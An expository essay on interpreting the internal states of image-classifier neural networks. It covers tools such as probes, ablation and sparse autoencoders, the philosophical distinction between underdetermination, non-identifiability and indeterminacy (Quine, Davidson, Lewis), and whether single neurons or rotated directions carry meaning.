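# When Several Interpretations of a Neural Network's Internal States Fit Equally Well

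## What it means to interpret a network's internal states

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers choose the training procedure and the examples, and training then sets the weights. Nobody can tell what the program has learned by reading through several million weights. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) defines interpretability as explaining what AI systems are doing in terms a human can understand. An interpretation assigns meanings or functions to the network's internal states. For example, it might say that one part stands for a floppy ear and another pushes the answer towards "spaniel". Researchers have proposed many such interpretations, some with good evidence behind them. But a single network may allow several that conflict, and the evidence may favour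 none of them over the others.

### From pixels to a label

Take a program that sorts photographs of dogs by breed. A photograph reaches it as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. At the far end the program gives a probability for every breed on its list. In between lie the hidden layers, which consist of simple units, the neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and turns any negative total into zero:

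*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is the constant, and *a* is the neuron's activation for that photograph. When *a* is large, researchers say the neuron fires. During training, a procedure runs through labelled photographs and adjusts the weights slightly so that the network assigns the correct breed a higher probability. No step in this procedure specifies what any hidden neuron should respond to.

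Real image networks run the same detector at every position in the picture, so one detector produces a map of activations. For most purposes, one can treat the highest value on the map as the detector's single activation for that picture.

For *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying what the hidden neurons in InceptionV1 respond to. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, along with many other things. In its early layers they found neurons that fire for edges and curves, and in later layers they found neurons for wheels, floppy ears and whole dog heads. They could also see from the weights how the network assembles a head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

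Together, a layer's activations can also serve as coordinates. If a layer has 500 neurons, each photograph produces 500 numbers, which fix a point in a 500-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of neurons. For example, if a layer has two neurons, a photograph that produces activations of 3 and 4 lies at the point (3, 4), and its position along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A single neuron is also a direction, the one along its own axis. Directions matter because a network may represent something with a mixture of neurons even when no single neuron in the mixture represents it.

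Suppose now that one hidden neuron in the dog classifier has these activations on six photographs. The numbers are invented.

| Photograph | Ears | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Basset hound, facing the camera | long, hanging | 9.2 |
| Labrador retriever, facing the camera | hanging | 7.6 |
| Beagle, in profile | one hanging ear in view | 6.8 |
| Border collie | half folded | 2.9 |
| German shepherd | upright | 0.3 |
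| Labrador retriever, from behind | out of view | 0.0 |

If a neuron fires on floppy-eared dogs, the obvious name for it is a floppy-ear detector. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) found several such detectors in GoogLeNet, each responding to slightly different ear droopiness, length and surroundings. They traced how these detectors contribute to the label "Labrador retriever". They also warned that naming a detector in words loses information, because the network may have picked up on something subtler than the name conveys.

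### Vehicle and content

Chalmers describes a representation as something internal that stands for something else, as the symbol "2" stands for a number. Philosophers call the part or pattern inside the network that does the representing the "vehicle", and what it stands for the "content". In the example, the vehicle is the neuron and the content, if the obvious reading is right, is a floppy ear.

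Interpretability papers often confuse parts of a network with the things those parts detect, because they use the word "feature" for both. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Williams (2024) collected examples. *Zoom In* says that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", using "features" to mean parts of the network. Elsewhere it describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog.

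Later definitions mostly use "feature" to mean something inside the network, but they disagree on what. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a much weaker definition, in which any subspace is a feature and experiments must determine whether it means anything. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the lack of a clear account of features among the field's most significant open questions.

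Distinguishing vehicle from content separates two kinds of disagreement. Two researchers may agree that the classifier represents floppy ears but disagree about the vehicle: one identifies it as the neuron in the table, the other as a direction that combines forty neurons. Or they may agree on the neuron but disagree about its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, treat these as distinct lines of research. Their requirements for representation are fairly strict. A vehicle must have the function of carrying information about something outside it, and must drive suitable behaviour by doing so. A neuron whose activation merely correlated with floppy ears, and which no later layer used, would not qualify.

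The floppy-ear neuron in the table is convenient for exposition, but readers shouldn't take it as typical. Many real neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. When they checked whether these share some subtle property, they found that the neuron was responding to whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have no common element. Kwon (2025) also stresses, in *Granular Concept Circuits*, that vision networks spread a concept over multiple neurons and layers, which a study of one neuron at a time will miss.

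### How researchers look inside

The simplest tool is the set of most-activating images. A researcher runs thousands of photographs through the network, sorts them by the neuron's activation, and looks at the top of the list. Here the top three all fit the description "floppy-eared dog", but "dog" describes them equally well.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) made this point in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with an imaginary neuron that fires for pets, and their calculation also works on the table above. If we count any activation over 5 as firing, the label "dog" is true of all three photographs on which the neuron fires, so a test that uses only those photographs gives it a perfect score. But "dog" is also true of the three on which the neuron does not fire. A fairer score divides the number of photographs that both fit the label and make the neuron fire by the number that do at least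 one of the two. "Hanging ears in view" then scores 3/3, "dog" 3/6 and "Labrador" 1/4. If the collie's half-folded ears count as hanging, the top score drops to 0.75, so the result depends on how "hanging" is defined. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 such scores, and looking only at highly activating inputs was among the methods that failed. They think an explanation should identify which inputs make the unit fire and which do not. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) had already criticized most methods for explaining only a neuron's highest activations.

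Feature visualisation uses an artificial image instead of photographs. A computer adjusts the image's pixels step by step to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. The results tend to look strange, but Olah and colleagues value them because the final image contains only what made the neuron fire more. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) starts from the label instead. It uses an image generator to make pictures of the labelled concept, then compares the neuron's average response to them with its response to pictures of other concepts.

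A probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a dog has floppy ears. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information in a form that a simple method can read. Joshi and colleagues argue that this success shows nothing about whether the network itself reads the information.

Researchers intervene on a network by changing an activation while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. In ablation, they replace the activation with a neutral value, such as zero or the neuron's average. In patching, they replace it with its value from a run on a different image.

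The last tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. It learns a long list of directions but may use only a few of them for each input. Researchers hope that each direction will have a single readable content even where the neurons do not. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the activations of an aircraft classifier and found that several of its directions corresponded to recognisable parts of aircraft. Sharma judged this partly by the oldest method, looking at the image patches that activated each direction most. A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate vehicles, but researchers still have to work out their contents.

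### What makes an interpretation a good one

Work on interpreting neural networks repeatedly uses three standards: a good interpretation fits the activations, predicts what the network will do, and correctly predicts the effects of interventions based on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes much the same sequence of proposing internal variables, deriving predictions from them, and intervening on the network to test those predictions.

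The floppy-ear reading does well on the first standard, as the table shows. To test the second, a researcher could edit the basset hound's photograph to give the dog upright ears. If the reading is right and the later layers use the neuron as expected, the neuron's activation should drop sharply and the probability of "basset hound" should fall. To test the third, the researcher could ablate the neuron and leave the photograph unchanged. Suppose the probability of "basset hound" then falls from 0.90 to 0.54. Barez and colleagues measure how necessary a component is by one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before, averaged over many inputs. On this one photograph that gives 1 − 0.54/0.90 = 0.4, so the neuron accounts for a good part of the prediction but not all of it. The researcher could also patch the neuron's activation on the basset, 9.2, into the run on the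 German shepherd, which should raise the probabilities of floppy-eared breeds.

How well an interpretation meets these standards is a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues report that circuits, the parts of a network that researchers say produce a given behaviour, are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. Their scheme for evaluating such claims has five dimensions, including whether the finding survives a change of random seed and whether people can understand and use it. It therefore makes more sense to compare interpretations than to ask whether one passes outright. An interpretation is admissible if it meets the stated standards at least as well as any rival does.

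The standards also support different kinds of claims. Joshi and colleagues use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with correlations at the bottom, the effects of deliberate changes in the middle, and at the top, what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the rung above. A successful ablation shows that changing this neuron changes the verdict on the photographs tested, but not that this is *the* floppy-ear mechanism, since other accounts of what the neuron does may be compatible with the same result. Joshi and colleagues call the remaining hypotheses an equivalence class. The experiments can identify this class but cannot determine which hypothesis in it is correct.

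More than one interpretation may pass all three standards. Barez and colleagues caution that a structure that tracks and controls a concept may be one of many that do so, and Williams and colleagues question the common assumption that a network has one true division into parts. The same problem can arise in interpreting a single neuron. Someone might say that the neuron in the table represents a flap of fur beside a face, rather than a floppy ear, and predict the same six activations and the same fall when a researcher sets the neuron to zero. A better experiment may distinguish the two interpretations. But if two conflicting interpretations pass all three standards equally well, have researchers failed to find out which one is right, or is there no fact about which one is right?

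## Indeterminacy, and what it should not be confused with

Whether there is a fact about which interpretation is correct affects what a researcher should do next, because more experiments may uncover that fact only if it exists. Even if it does, the researcher's scoring method may rate the rival interpretations equally no matter how many experiments it includes.

### Three definitions

Underdetermination means that the available evidence does not settle which interpretation is right, though further evidence might. Suppose that in the table of six photographs, the three dogs that made the neuron fire were standing on grass and the other three were indoors. Then "floppy ear" and "grass" fit the activations equally well, and a photograph of a basset hound on a kitchen floor would distinguish between them. There was already a fact about what the neuron responded to, and nothing was wrong with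 comparing labels against activations, but the researcher needed another photograph.

Non-identifiability is the failure of a method's own standards to single out one interpretation, even with unlimited data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability, defines its opposite formally. An interpretability task consists of a set of candidate explanations, a distribution μ over questions about the network, and a measure D of how far apart two answers are. Each candidate *e* then has an average error:

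L(*e*) = the average, over questions *q* drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed beforehand to ignore.

In the paper's worked example, a network takes an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The candidate explanations are the circuits containing A alone, B alone, both, or neither. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every node outside it to zero and compares the output with that of the whole network.

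| Question | Whole network | A alone | B alone | A and B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A method that uses only the first two questions leaves three circuits tied with no errors, however many times it is run. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie, because A alone and B alone are the same size. The last two questions eliminate every circuit except "A and B", so there is a right answer that the method cannot find. The researcher might already have the answers to those two questions from another experiment. The available evidence would then identify the circuit, so there would be no underdetermination, but the method would still be non-identifiable because its score leaves those answers out.

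Indeterminacy occurs when no fact, known or unknown, settles which of several conflicting admissible interpretations is right. It rules out underdetermination between the same interpretations, since further evidence cannot settle what no fact settles. It can occur without non-identifiability if a method has a tie-break. Suppose no fact settles whether the neuron in the table represents a floppy ear or a flap of fur beside a face. A method that breaks ties by picking the shorter label will choose "floppy ear" every time, even though the length of a label has no bearing on what a neuron represents.

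That example assumed that no fact settles the matter. Showing that this is ever true is much harder, and the best-known attempt concerns human language.

### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked how someone could translate an unknown language without a dictionary or a bilingual speaker to help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out his argument. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and a translator guesses that this means "rabbit". When she points to other rabbits and asks "Gavagai?", the speaker agrees, and when she points to an owl, he disagrees. A second translator guesses that the word means "undetached rabbit part". Everything that supports the first guess also supports the second, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one.

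One objection is that the translator can decide by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that gavagai. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" should mean the whole rabbit, since an ear and a foot are different parts. Quine replied that the translator has to translate "is the same as" before she can ask the question. The second translator can take it to mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a yes fits his guess too. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed stronger versions of the objection. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard have defended Quine, arguing that a translator can always accommodate such evidence by adjusting something else, though the result may be odd.

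So far this might be only underdetermination, as Noam Chomsky objected. Every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation is worse off than physics, because two translators who accept the same complete theory of nature, and so agree on every physical fact, can still translate the speaker differently. He also held that there are no facts about a subject unless the physical facts fix them. He concluded that there is "no fact of the matter" about which translation is right.

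In *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, Nimtz (2005) separates the two premises of arguments for indeterminacy. The first is that meaning depends only on facts of a certain type. The second is that all the facts of that type, taken together, are compatible with many radically different interpretations. For Quine, these facts were what a speaker would assent to or dissent from under given stimulation. A critic can therefore object that Quine left out relevant facts, or that the facts he allowed rule out more interpretations than he thought.

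Donald Davidson's later "radical interpreter" observes the speaker's behaviour and surroundings, and also knows which sentences the speaker holds true and when. She then assumes that the speaker is largely rational and believes much of what she would believe. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, doubts that Davidson was entitled to the extra evidence. Holding a sentence true is already a mental state, so if interpreters may start from that, it is unclear why they may not start from beliefs.

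Even with this help, Davidson thought some indeterminacy remains. If a speaker calls emeralds "blue", an interpreter can say that she means green and correctly believes emeralds are green, or that she means blue and wrongly believes they are blue. Both accounts explain what she says, and nothing in the world decides between them. Unlike Quine, Davidson did not infer that there are no facts about meaning.

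David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a speaker, Karl. Among other constraints, an interpretation had to make sense of Karl's actions, credit him with roughly the beliefs and desires he ought to have, and treat him as mostly asserting what he believes. Lewis expected that no two radically different interpretations would meet all the constraints perfectly. If two did, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints. Lewis was expressing confidence more than giving an argument, but his position shows how much the number of acceptable interpretations depends on which constraints are imposed.

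Byrne points out that Lewis was asking how the physical facts make it the case that Karl means one thing and not another, rather than how anyone could discover what Karl means. Byrne adds that the translator in Quine's story could be God without affecting the argument.

A researcher studying an image classifier is in a position closer to Lewis's than to Quine's, because in principle she can read every weight, record every activation and force any neuron to any value. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock object that Quine's conclusion would leave speakers not knowing what they themselves mean, which seems absurd. She can't make the same objection about a dog classifier, because it has no such knowledge of its own neurons.

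### The permutation argument

Quine later preferred an argument that does not rely on guesses about the rabbit example. Hilary Putnam also used a version of it, and J. R. G. Williams gives a full proof in *The Inscrutability of Reference* (2005). The argument starts from an ordinary interpretation of a language and mechanically builds another one.

A simple example is a world that contains three dogs: a basset, a beagle and a shepherd. The language has a name for each ("Bo", "Bea" and "Shep"), one predicate ("is floppy-eared"), and words such as "not", "and", "everything" and "something". A permutation is a rule that sends each dog to one dog, so that every dog has exactly one dog sent to it. One permutation sends the basset to the beagle, the beagle to the shepherd, and the shepherd to the basset. In the new interpretation, each name refers to the dog to which this permutation sends its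 old referent, and the predicate applies to the dogs to which the permutation sends those it used to apply to.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bo" | the basset | the beagle |
| "Bea" | the beagle | the shepherd |
| "Shep" | the shepherd | the basset |
| "is floppy-eared" | the basset and the beagle | the beagle and the shepherd |
| "Bo is floppy-eared" | true | true |
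| "Bea is floppy-eared" | true | true |
| "Shep is floppy-eared" | false | false |
| "Something is floppy-eared" | true | true |
| "Everything is floppy-eared" | false | false |

Every name has a new referent and the predicate applies to a different pair of dogs, but every sentence keeps its truth value. If a name *c* used to refer to *x*, it now refers to φ(*x*), where φ is the permutation. A predicate F now applies to φ(*x*) exactly when it used to apply to *x*. So "*c* is F" is true in the new interpretation exactly when it was true in the old one. "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they apply to. "Something" and "everything" depend on how many things the predicate applies to, and the permutation preserves that number. The same reasoning covers a language with any number of names and predicates.

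Nimtz notes that keeping truth values is not enough. People assent to "It's raining" on some days and not on others, so an interpretation has to give the conditions under which each sentence would be true. The argument still works if we apply the rule in every possible situation. If the shepherd's ears drooped and the other dogs' ears stood up, "is floppy-eared" would apply only to the shepherd on the ordinary interpretation. On the permuted one it would apply only to the basset, and since "Shep" now refers to the basset, "Shep is floppy-eared" would still be true.

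But Nimtz thinks the argument leaves out too much about how people use words. Speakers assent to whole sentences in whole situations, but particular things in those situations also prompt particular utterances. If the basset coming into the room regularly makes people say "Bo", then an interpretation on which "Bo" refers to a beagle asleep next door conflicts with the facts about use. Nimtz concludes that these facts rule out all but some rather exceptional permutations.

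Putnam argued that no added constraint, such as "a name refers to what causes its use", can settle what words refer to, because we can reinterpret the words in the constraint too, including "refers" and "causes". This seems to miss the point, since the proposal was that the causal connection itself ties a name to the thing it names, and reinterpreting the word "causes" doesn't change that connection.

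An image classifier's causal connections are unusually easy to inspect, so wholesale permutations of what its states refer to seem to pose little threat. Causal connections are less help in deciding whether a state refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts, because light from a rabbit is also light from its parts. Similarly, pixels that show a floppy ear may also show a flap of fur beside a face, in which case a state causally linked to one is also linked to the other.

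### Lewis's reply, and what it costs

Lewis's own answer to Putnam was that some things are better candidates for reference than others. His example of a bad candidate was Nelson Goodman's "grue", which describes anything that is green up to some future time *t* and blue afterwards. Everything that people have so far called "green" fits "grue" equally well. Lewis held that "green" nevertheless means green, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. This makes green the more natural property, and so the more eligible meaning. Rabbits are likewise more eligible than undetached rabbit parts. The permuted predicate in the table is a poor candidate by this standard, since it means something like "comes next after a floppy-eared dog in the order basset, beagle, shepherd".

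The obvious measure of naturalness is the length of a definition, but length depends on the vocabulary we start from. Let "bleen" mean blue up to *t* and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue up to *t* and bleen afterwards, and would find "green" the complicated word. So length only counts if one vocabulary is the right one to start from, which Lewis accepted. He took it to be a basic fact about the world that some properties are perfectly natural, and measured the naturalness of others by their distance from these. Bas van Fraassen rejects the idea that any properties are privileged in this way. To a reader who shares his doubts, Lewis has replaced the question of which referent is right with the question of which property is natural, and has answered the second by stipulation.

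Williams examines six objections to Lewis's reply and thinks three can be answered without major concessions. The most serious of the others is that Lewis located the perfectly natural properties in microphysics, so every property we refer to would need a finite definition in terms of things like charge and spin. Williams calls the assumption that such definitions exist "wildly overambitious". He also argues that if there are no natural properties at a larger scale, there could be a world that looks just like ours in which the best interpretation of our language makes every name refer to a number. Accepting natural properties at the level of biology or psychology as well would avoid these problems, but Lewis did not accept them.

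This matters for the dog classifier because floppy ears and flaps of fur are both far from microphysics, and it is hard to say which has the shorter definition in terms of charge and spin. Even if human words do refer to natural properties, it would take a further argument to show that neurons in a network trained on pixels do the same.

### Vagueness, relabelling and level of detail

Several things look like indeterminacy but are less troubling. One is vagueness. Two researchers may disagree about whether the border collie's half-folded ears count as hanging, and there may be no fact that settles it. They can remove the vagueness by stipulating how far an ear must fold to count, and whatever they stipulate, they will agree that the basset hound's ears hang. Nimtz stresses that Quine's and Davidson's arguments for indeterminacy would apply even to a language with no vague words.

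The line between vagueness and indeterminacy is not perfectly sharp. Williams notes that one can treat vagueness as a mild failure of reference, in which nothing settles which of several precise meanings a word has. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, separates divergence in fine details from radical divergence, and takes only the radical sort to be Quine's subject. "Rabbit" and "rabbit part" diverge radically because they differ even in the most ordinary cases, when a rabbit is in full view. Bostrom found no good argument for or against Quine's thesis, but guessed that there is probably not much radical indeterminacy.

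Mere relabelling is easier to recognise. If one team numbers the neurons from the left and another from the right, their reports will look different, but a conversion table turns each into the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows for this in its definition of identifiability, under which researchers may agree to ignore a rotation of the coordinates. Davidson also counted the permuted references as relabelling, comparing them to temperature scales.

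Two interpretations can be symmetric without being relabellings of each other. In the network with two copying nodes, A and B play identical roles, so swapping them changes nothing. But "A alone produces the output" and "B alone produces the output" are still different claims about that network. As the table shows, they imply different results when a researcher forces A to 1.

Finally, two descriptions may both be true and differ only in their level of detail. For example, "This layer detects dog heads" is compatible with a list of the layer's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and holds that a network has no single correct explanation, because the right kind of description depends on what people want it for. It adds that once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, which explanation does best is objective. Having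 a choice of purposes is therefore not indeterminacy, which would require rival explanations to remain after everyone has agreed on the purpose.

### Four ways for an interpretation to go wrong

Rival interpretations can also appear because a method has failed. The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. It tested thousands of locations, so some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

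The paper distinguishes four failures in interpretability research. Estimation error, as in the salmon example, means that the result depends on chance, the sample or the settings. A different set of photographs would have given the neuron another label. Misspecification means that even the best permitted explanation fits badly, as when researchers look for a single floppy-ear neuron in a network that spreads the information over forty neurons. Non-identifiability means that different explanations fit equally well, as A alone and B alone do. The last failure is a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what they claim, as when they train a probe to read ear shape from a layer and then report that the network uses ear shape.

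The paper's own experiments are on language models, and they ask how much a method finds in a network that has learned nothing. The first used BERT, a language model from 2018, with its weights replaced by random numbers. Probes trained on its activations could still tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance. For a stricter comparison, the researchers trained probes on the real BERT and on 100 randomised copies, and calculated

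*p* = (1 + the number of randomised copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (100 + 1)

A low *p* means that random networks rarely do as well. In the film-review test, probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A random network still preserves a good deal of information about its input words, which a probe can pick up.

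The third test was more encouraging. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The initial word representations accounted for about 45% of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the last layers. So training had added some information about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

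These experiments are good evidence of estimation error and mismatched claims, but they provide little evidence about indeterminacy, because a randomised network has no learned mechanism that two interpretations could describe differently. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and claims that it affects the most common interpretability tasks. It bases this claim on the two-node example and on earlier work, including studies that found many incompatible circuits for one behaviour. Some of that work also found that networks often compensate when a researcher ablates an important component, as one would expect if several pathways can each produce the same behaviour.

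Even widespread non-identifiability would not show that there is no fact about which algorithm a network implements. The paper notes that someone who believes the network implements one true algorithm can accept the whole argument and still look for evidence that singles that algorithm out. As long as some candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can shrink the set of tied candidates but never enlarge it. Two extra questions were enough to separate the candidates in the two-node network, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will do so.

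Non-identifiability becomes indeterminacy only when no relevant fact decides between the conflicting interpretations. Even if two interpretations fit the results of every possible experiment on the network equally well, other facts, such as how training shaped the neuron, might decide between them. This is why Nimtz's first premise, about which facts meaning depends on, matters so much.

### Testing for a real conflict

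All of this assumes that the two interpretations disagree, which is worth checking first. Bostrom describes Quine's rival translation manuals as working individually but not in alternation. In the example of the three dogs, if we take the names from the permuted interpretation and the predicate from the ordinary one, "Bea is floppy-eared" means that the shepherd has floppy ears, which is false, and "Shep is floppy-eared" is true.

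That test catches too much, however. A driver who took alternate distances from a map in miles and a map in kilometres would also get nonsense, and the maps do not disagree. The test needs some preparation:

1. State both interpretations in one vocabulary, converting units and labels where necessary. If they now make the same claims, the difference was relabelling.
2. Make sure that they concern the same part of the same network, at the same level of detail, and sharpen any vague terms on which the dispute depends.
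3. Join them with "and". If the combined statement could be true, researchers can keep both.
4. If it could not, find a particular question to which the two interpretations give opposite answers.

The two interpretations in the emerald case contradict each other, because one says that the speaker has a false belief about emeralds and the other says that she does not. The case of the permuted dogs is harder to classify. "'Bo' refers to the basset" contradicts "'Bo' refers to the beagle" only if "refers" means the same in both, and Davidson's comparison with temperature scales implies that it does not.

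A suitable question about the neuron in the dog classifier would be whether it has made a mistake. Suppose a researcher shows the network a dog that has lost its ears but has long tufts of fur on its cheeks, and the neuron fires. This activation is consistent with the neuron representing either floppy ears or flaps of fur beside a face, but it is an error only under the first interpretation.

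## Which parts of an image classifier carry meaning

Asking whether a neuron has made a mistake assumes that the neuron represents something. The part of a layer that carries meaning could instead be a direction that mixes many neurons, a group of neurons that respond to the same thing, or one of the directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned. These options divide the same activations in different ways, so the question is whether anything about the network favours one division.

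### Rotating a layer

Suppose a layer has two neurons and, for now, is linear, meaning its neurons pass on their totals without changing negative ones to zero. Photograph A produces activations of 3 and 4, and photograph B produces 0 and 5. A unit in the next layer multiplies the first activation by 2 and the second by 1, then adds the results.

We can describe the same two points with different axes, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are at right angles to each other. The matrix *R*, whose rows are these axes, rotates the old activations *h* to *Rh*. To compensate, we replace the next layer's weights *W* with *WR*ᵀ, where *R*ᵀ reverses the rotation.

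| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for photograph A | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Activations for photograph B | (0, 5) | (4, 3) |
| Next layer's weights | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Total for A | 10 | 10 |
| Total for B | 5 | 5 |

The totals agree for every photograph and every rotation:

(*WR*ᵀ)(*Rh*) = *W*(*R*ᵀ*R*)*h* = *Wh*

*R*ᵀ*R* drops out because a rotation followed by its reverse leaves every point where it was. An engineer could build the rotated version as a separate network by rotating the weights that feed the layer as well. Its neurons would compute 5 and 0 for photograph A directly, and its output would match the original's on every photograph.

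So the behaviour of a linear layer gives no reason to prefer its neurons to the rotated directions. Counting active units doesn't help either, because A activates two units and B activates one on the original axes, while A activates one and B activates two on the rotated axes.

The rotation by itself only relabels the activations, since a formula converts each set of numbers into the other. Researchers disagree when one claims that the neurons are the units that carry meaning and another claims that the rotated directions are.

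### What the nonlinearity changes

In a real image classifier, each neuron separately turns a negative total into zero. Suppose a photograph gives the two neurons totals of 3 and −4. They output 3 and 0. If we rotate the totals first, they become −1.4 and −4.8, and both outputs are zero. Rotating the weights therefore no longer produces an equivalent network, and the neurons' own axes have a special role in the computation.

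A few changes to the network still don't change its output. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that one can always reorder the neurons. With this nonlinearity, one can also double a neuron's total and halve the weights from that neuron to the next layer. But neither change mixes one neuron with another.

The zeroing step makes neurons special only in how the layer produces its activations. The next layer takes weighted sums of the activations after that step, so we can rotate them and counter-rotate the next layer's weights, exactly as before, without changing the output. The next layer can therefore use a mixture of neurons as easily as a single one. The asymmetry might lead training to line meanings up with neurons, but that has to be tested by experiment.

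*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to individual neurons. But doubling an activation along a "floppy ear" direction may do something quite different from doubling the evidence for floppy ears. A network may be in superposition, representing more things than a layer has room for at right angles, so that the directions interfere with one another. Nonlinearities help reduce the effects of this interference, but they also mean that scaling up a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off.

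### Random directions against single neurons

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether single neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. They compared the images that most activated single neurons with the images *x* whose layer activations φ(*x*) lay furthest along a random direction *v*. They used images that the network had not seen in training, and ran the comparison first on a network that classifies handwritten digits and then on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier.

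For one neuron in the digit network, the top images were 5s, 0s and 6s that shared a round lower stroke. For one random direction, the top images were 5s and 0s, which Szegedy and colleagues described as having a straight upper stroke or a round lower one. AlexNet gave similar results. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole, and that the neurons' axes are no better for inspecting it than random directions. They judged the images by eye and gave no score.

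In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score and reached the opposite result. They collected images in which people had marked where each of more than a thousand concepts appeared, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts ranged from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, they kept only the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then scored the overlap between these places and those marked for a concept, as with the six dog photographs, by dividing the area that both cover by the area that at least one covers.

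A neuron counted as a detector for the concept it scored highest on if that score exceeded 0.04. The researchers took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, applied a random rotation, and scored the 256 rotated directions in the same way. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Rotating only part of the way reduced the number by less.

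Bau and colleagues pointed out that the rotated layer contained the same information, because the rest of the network could undo the rotation. So training produced the match between neurons and concepts, but the network's accuracy did not require it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer 2017 paper on the method, found that rotation significantly reduced this match in both networks it tested.

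The two experiments' results seem to conflict because they tested different things. A person looking at the few images that activate a random direction most strongly will usually find something the images share, especially if descriptions like "a straight upper stroke or a round lower one" are allowed. That test ignores weaker activations, and looking only at the top images was among the methods that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks. Network Dissection required a direction to match a word from a fixed English list and to respond in the right part of the image. It is the stronger test, though it penalises any direction whose content is missing from the list.

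The result shows only that single neurons match concepts better than random directions do. A random direction in a layer of 256 neurons mixes nearly all of them, so it is a weak baseline. A carefully chosen direction, such as one that mixes four neurons that each respond to some kind of ear, might match "ear" better than any single neuron does.

### The case against single neurons

Even before Network Dissection, some neurons looked like poor candidates for parts that carry meaning. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) optimised images to activate neurons in the late layers of a classifier. For one neuron, the result was a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever the optimisation started.

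Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that single neurons generally do not represent human concepts. For part of a network to represent a concept, he says, it must activate when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. He accepts that networks may well learn some human concepts, but thinks the evidence that they store them in individual neurons is very weak.

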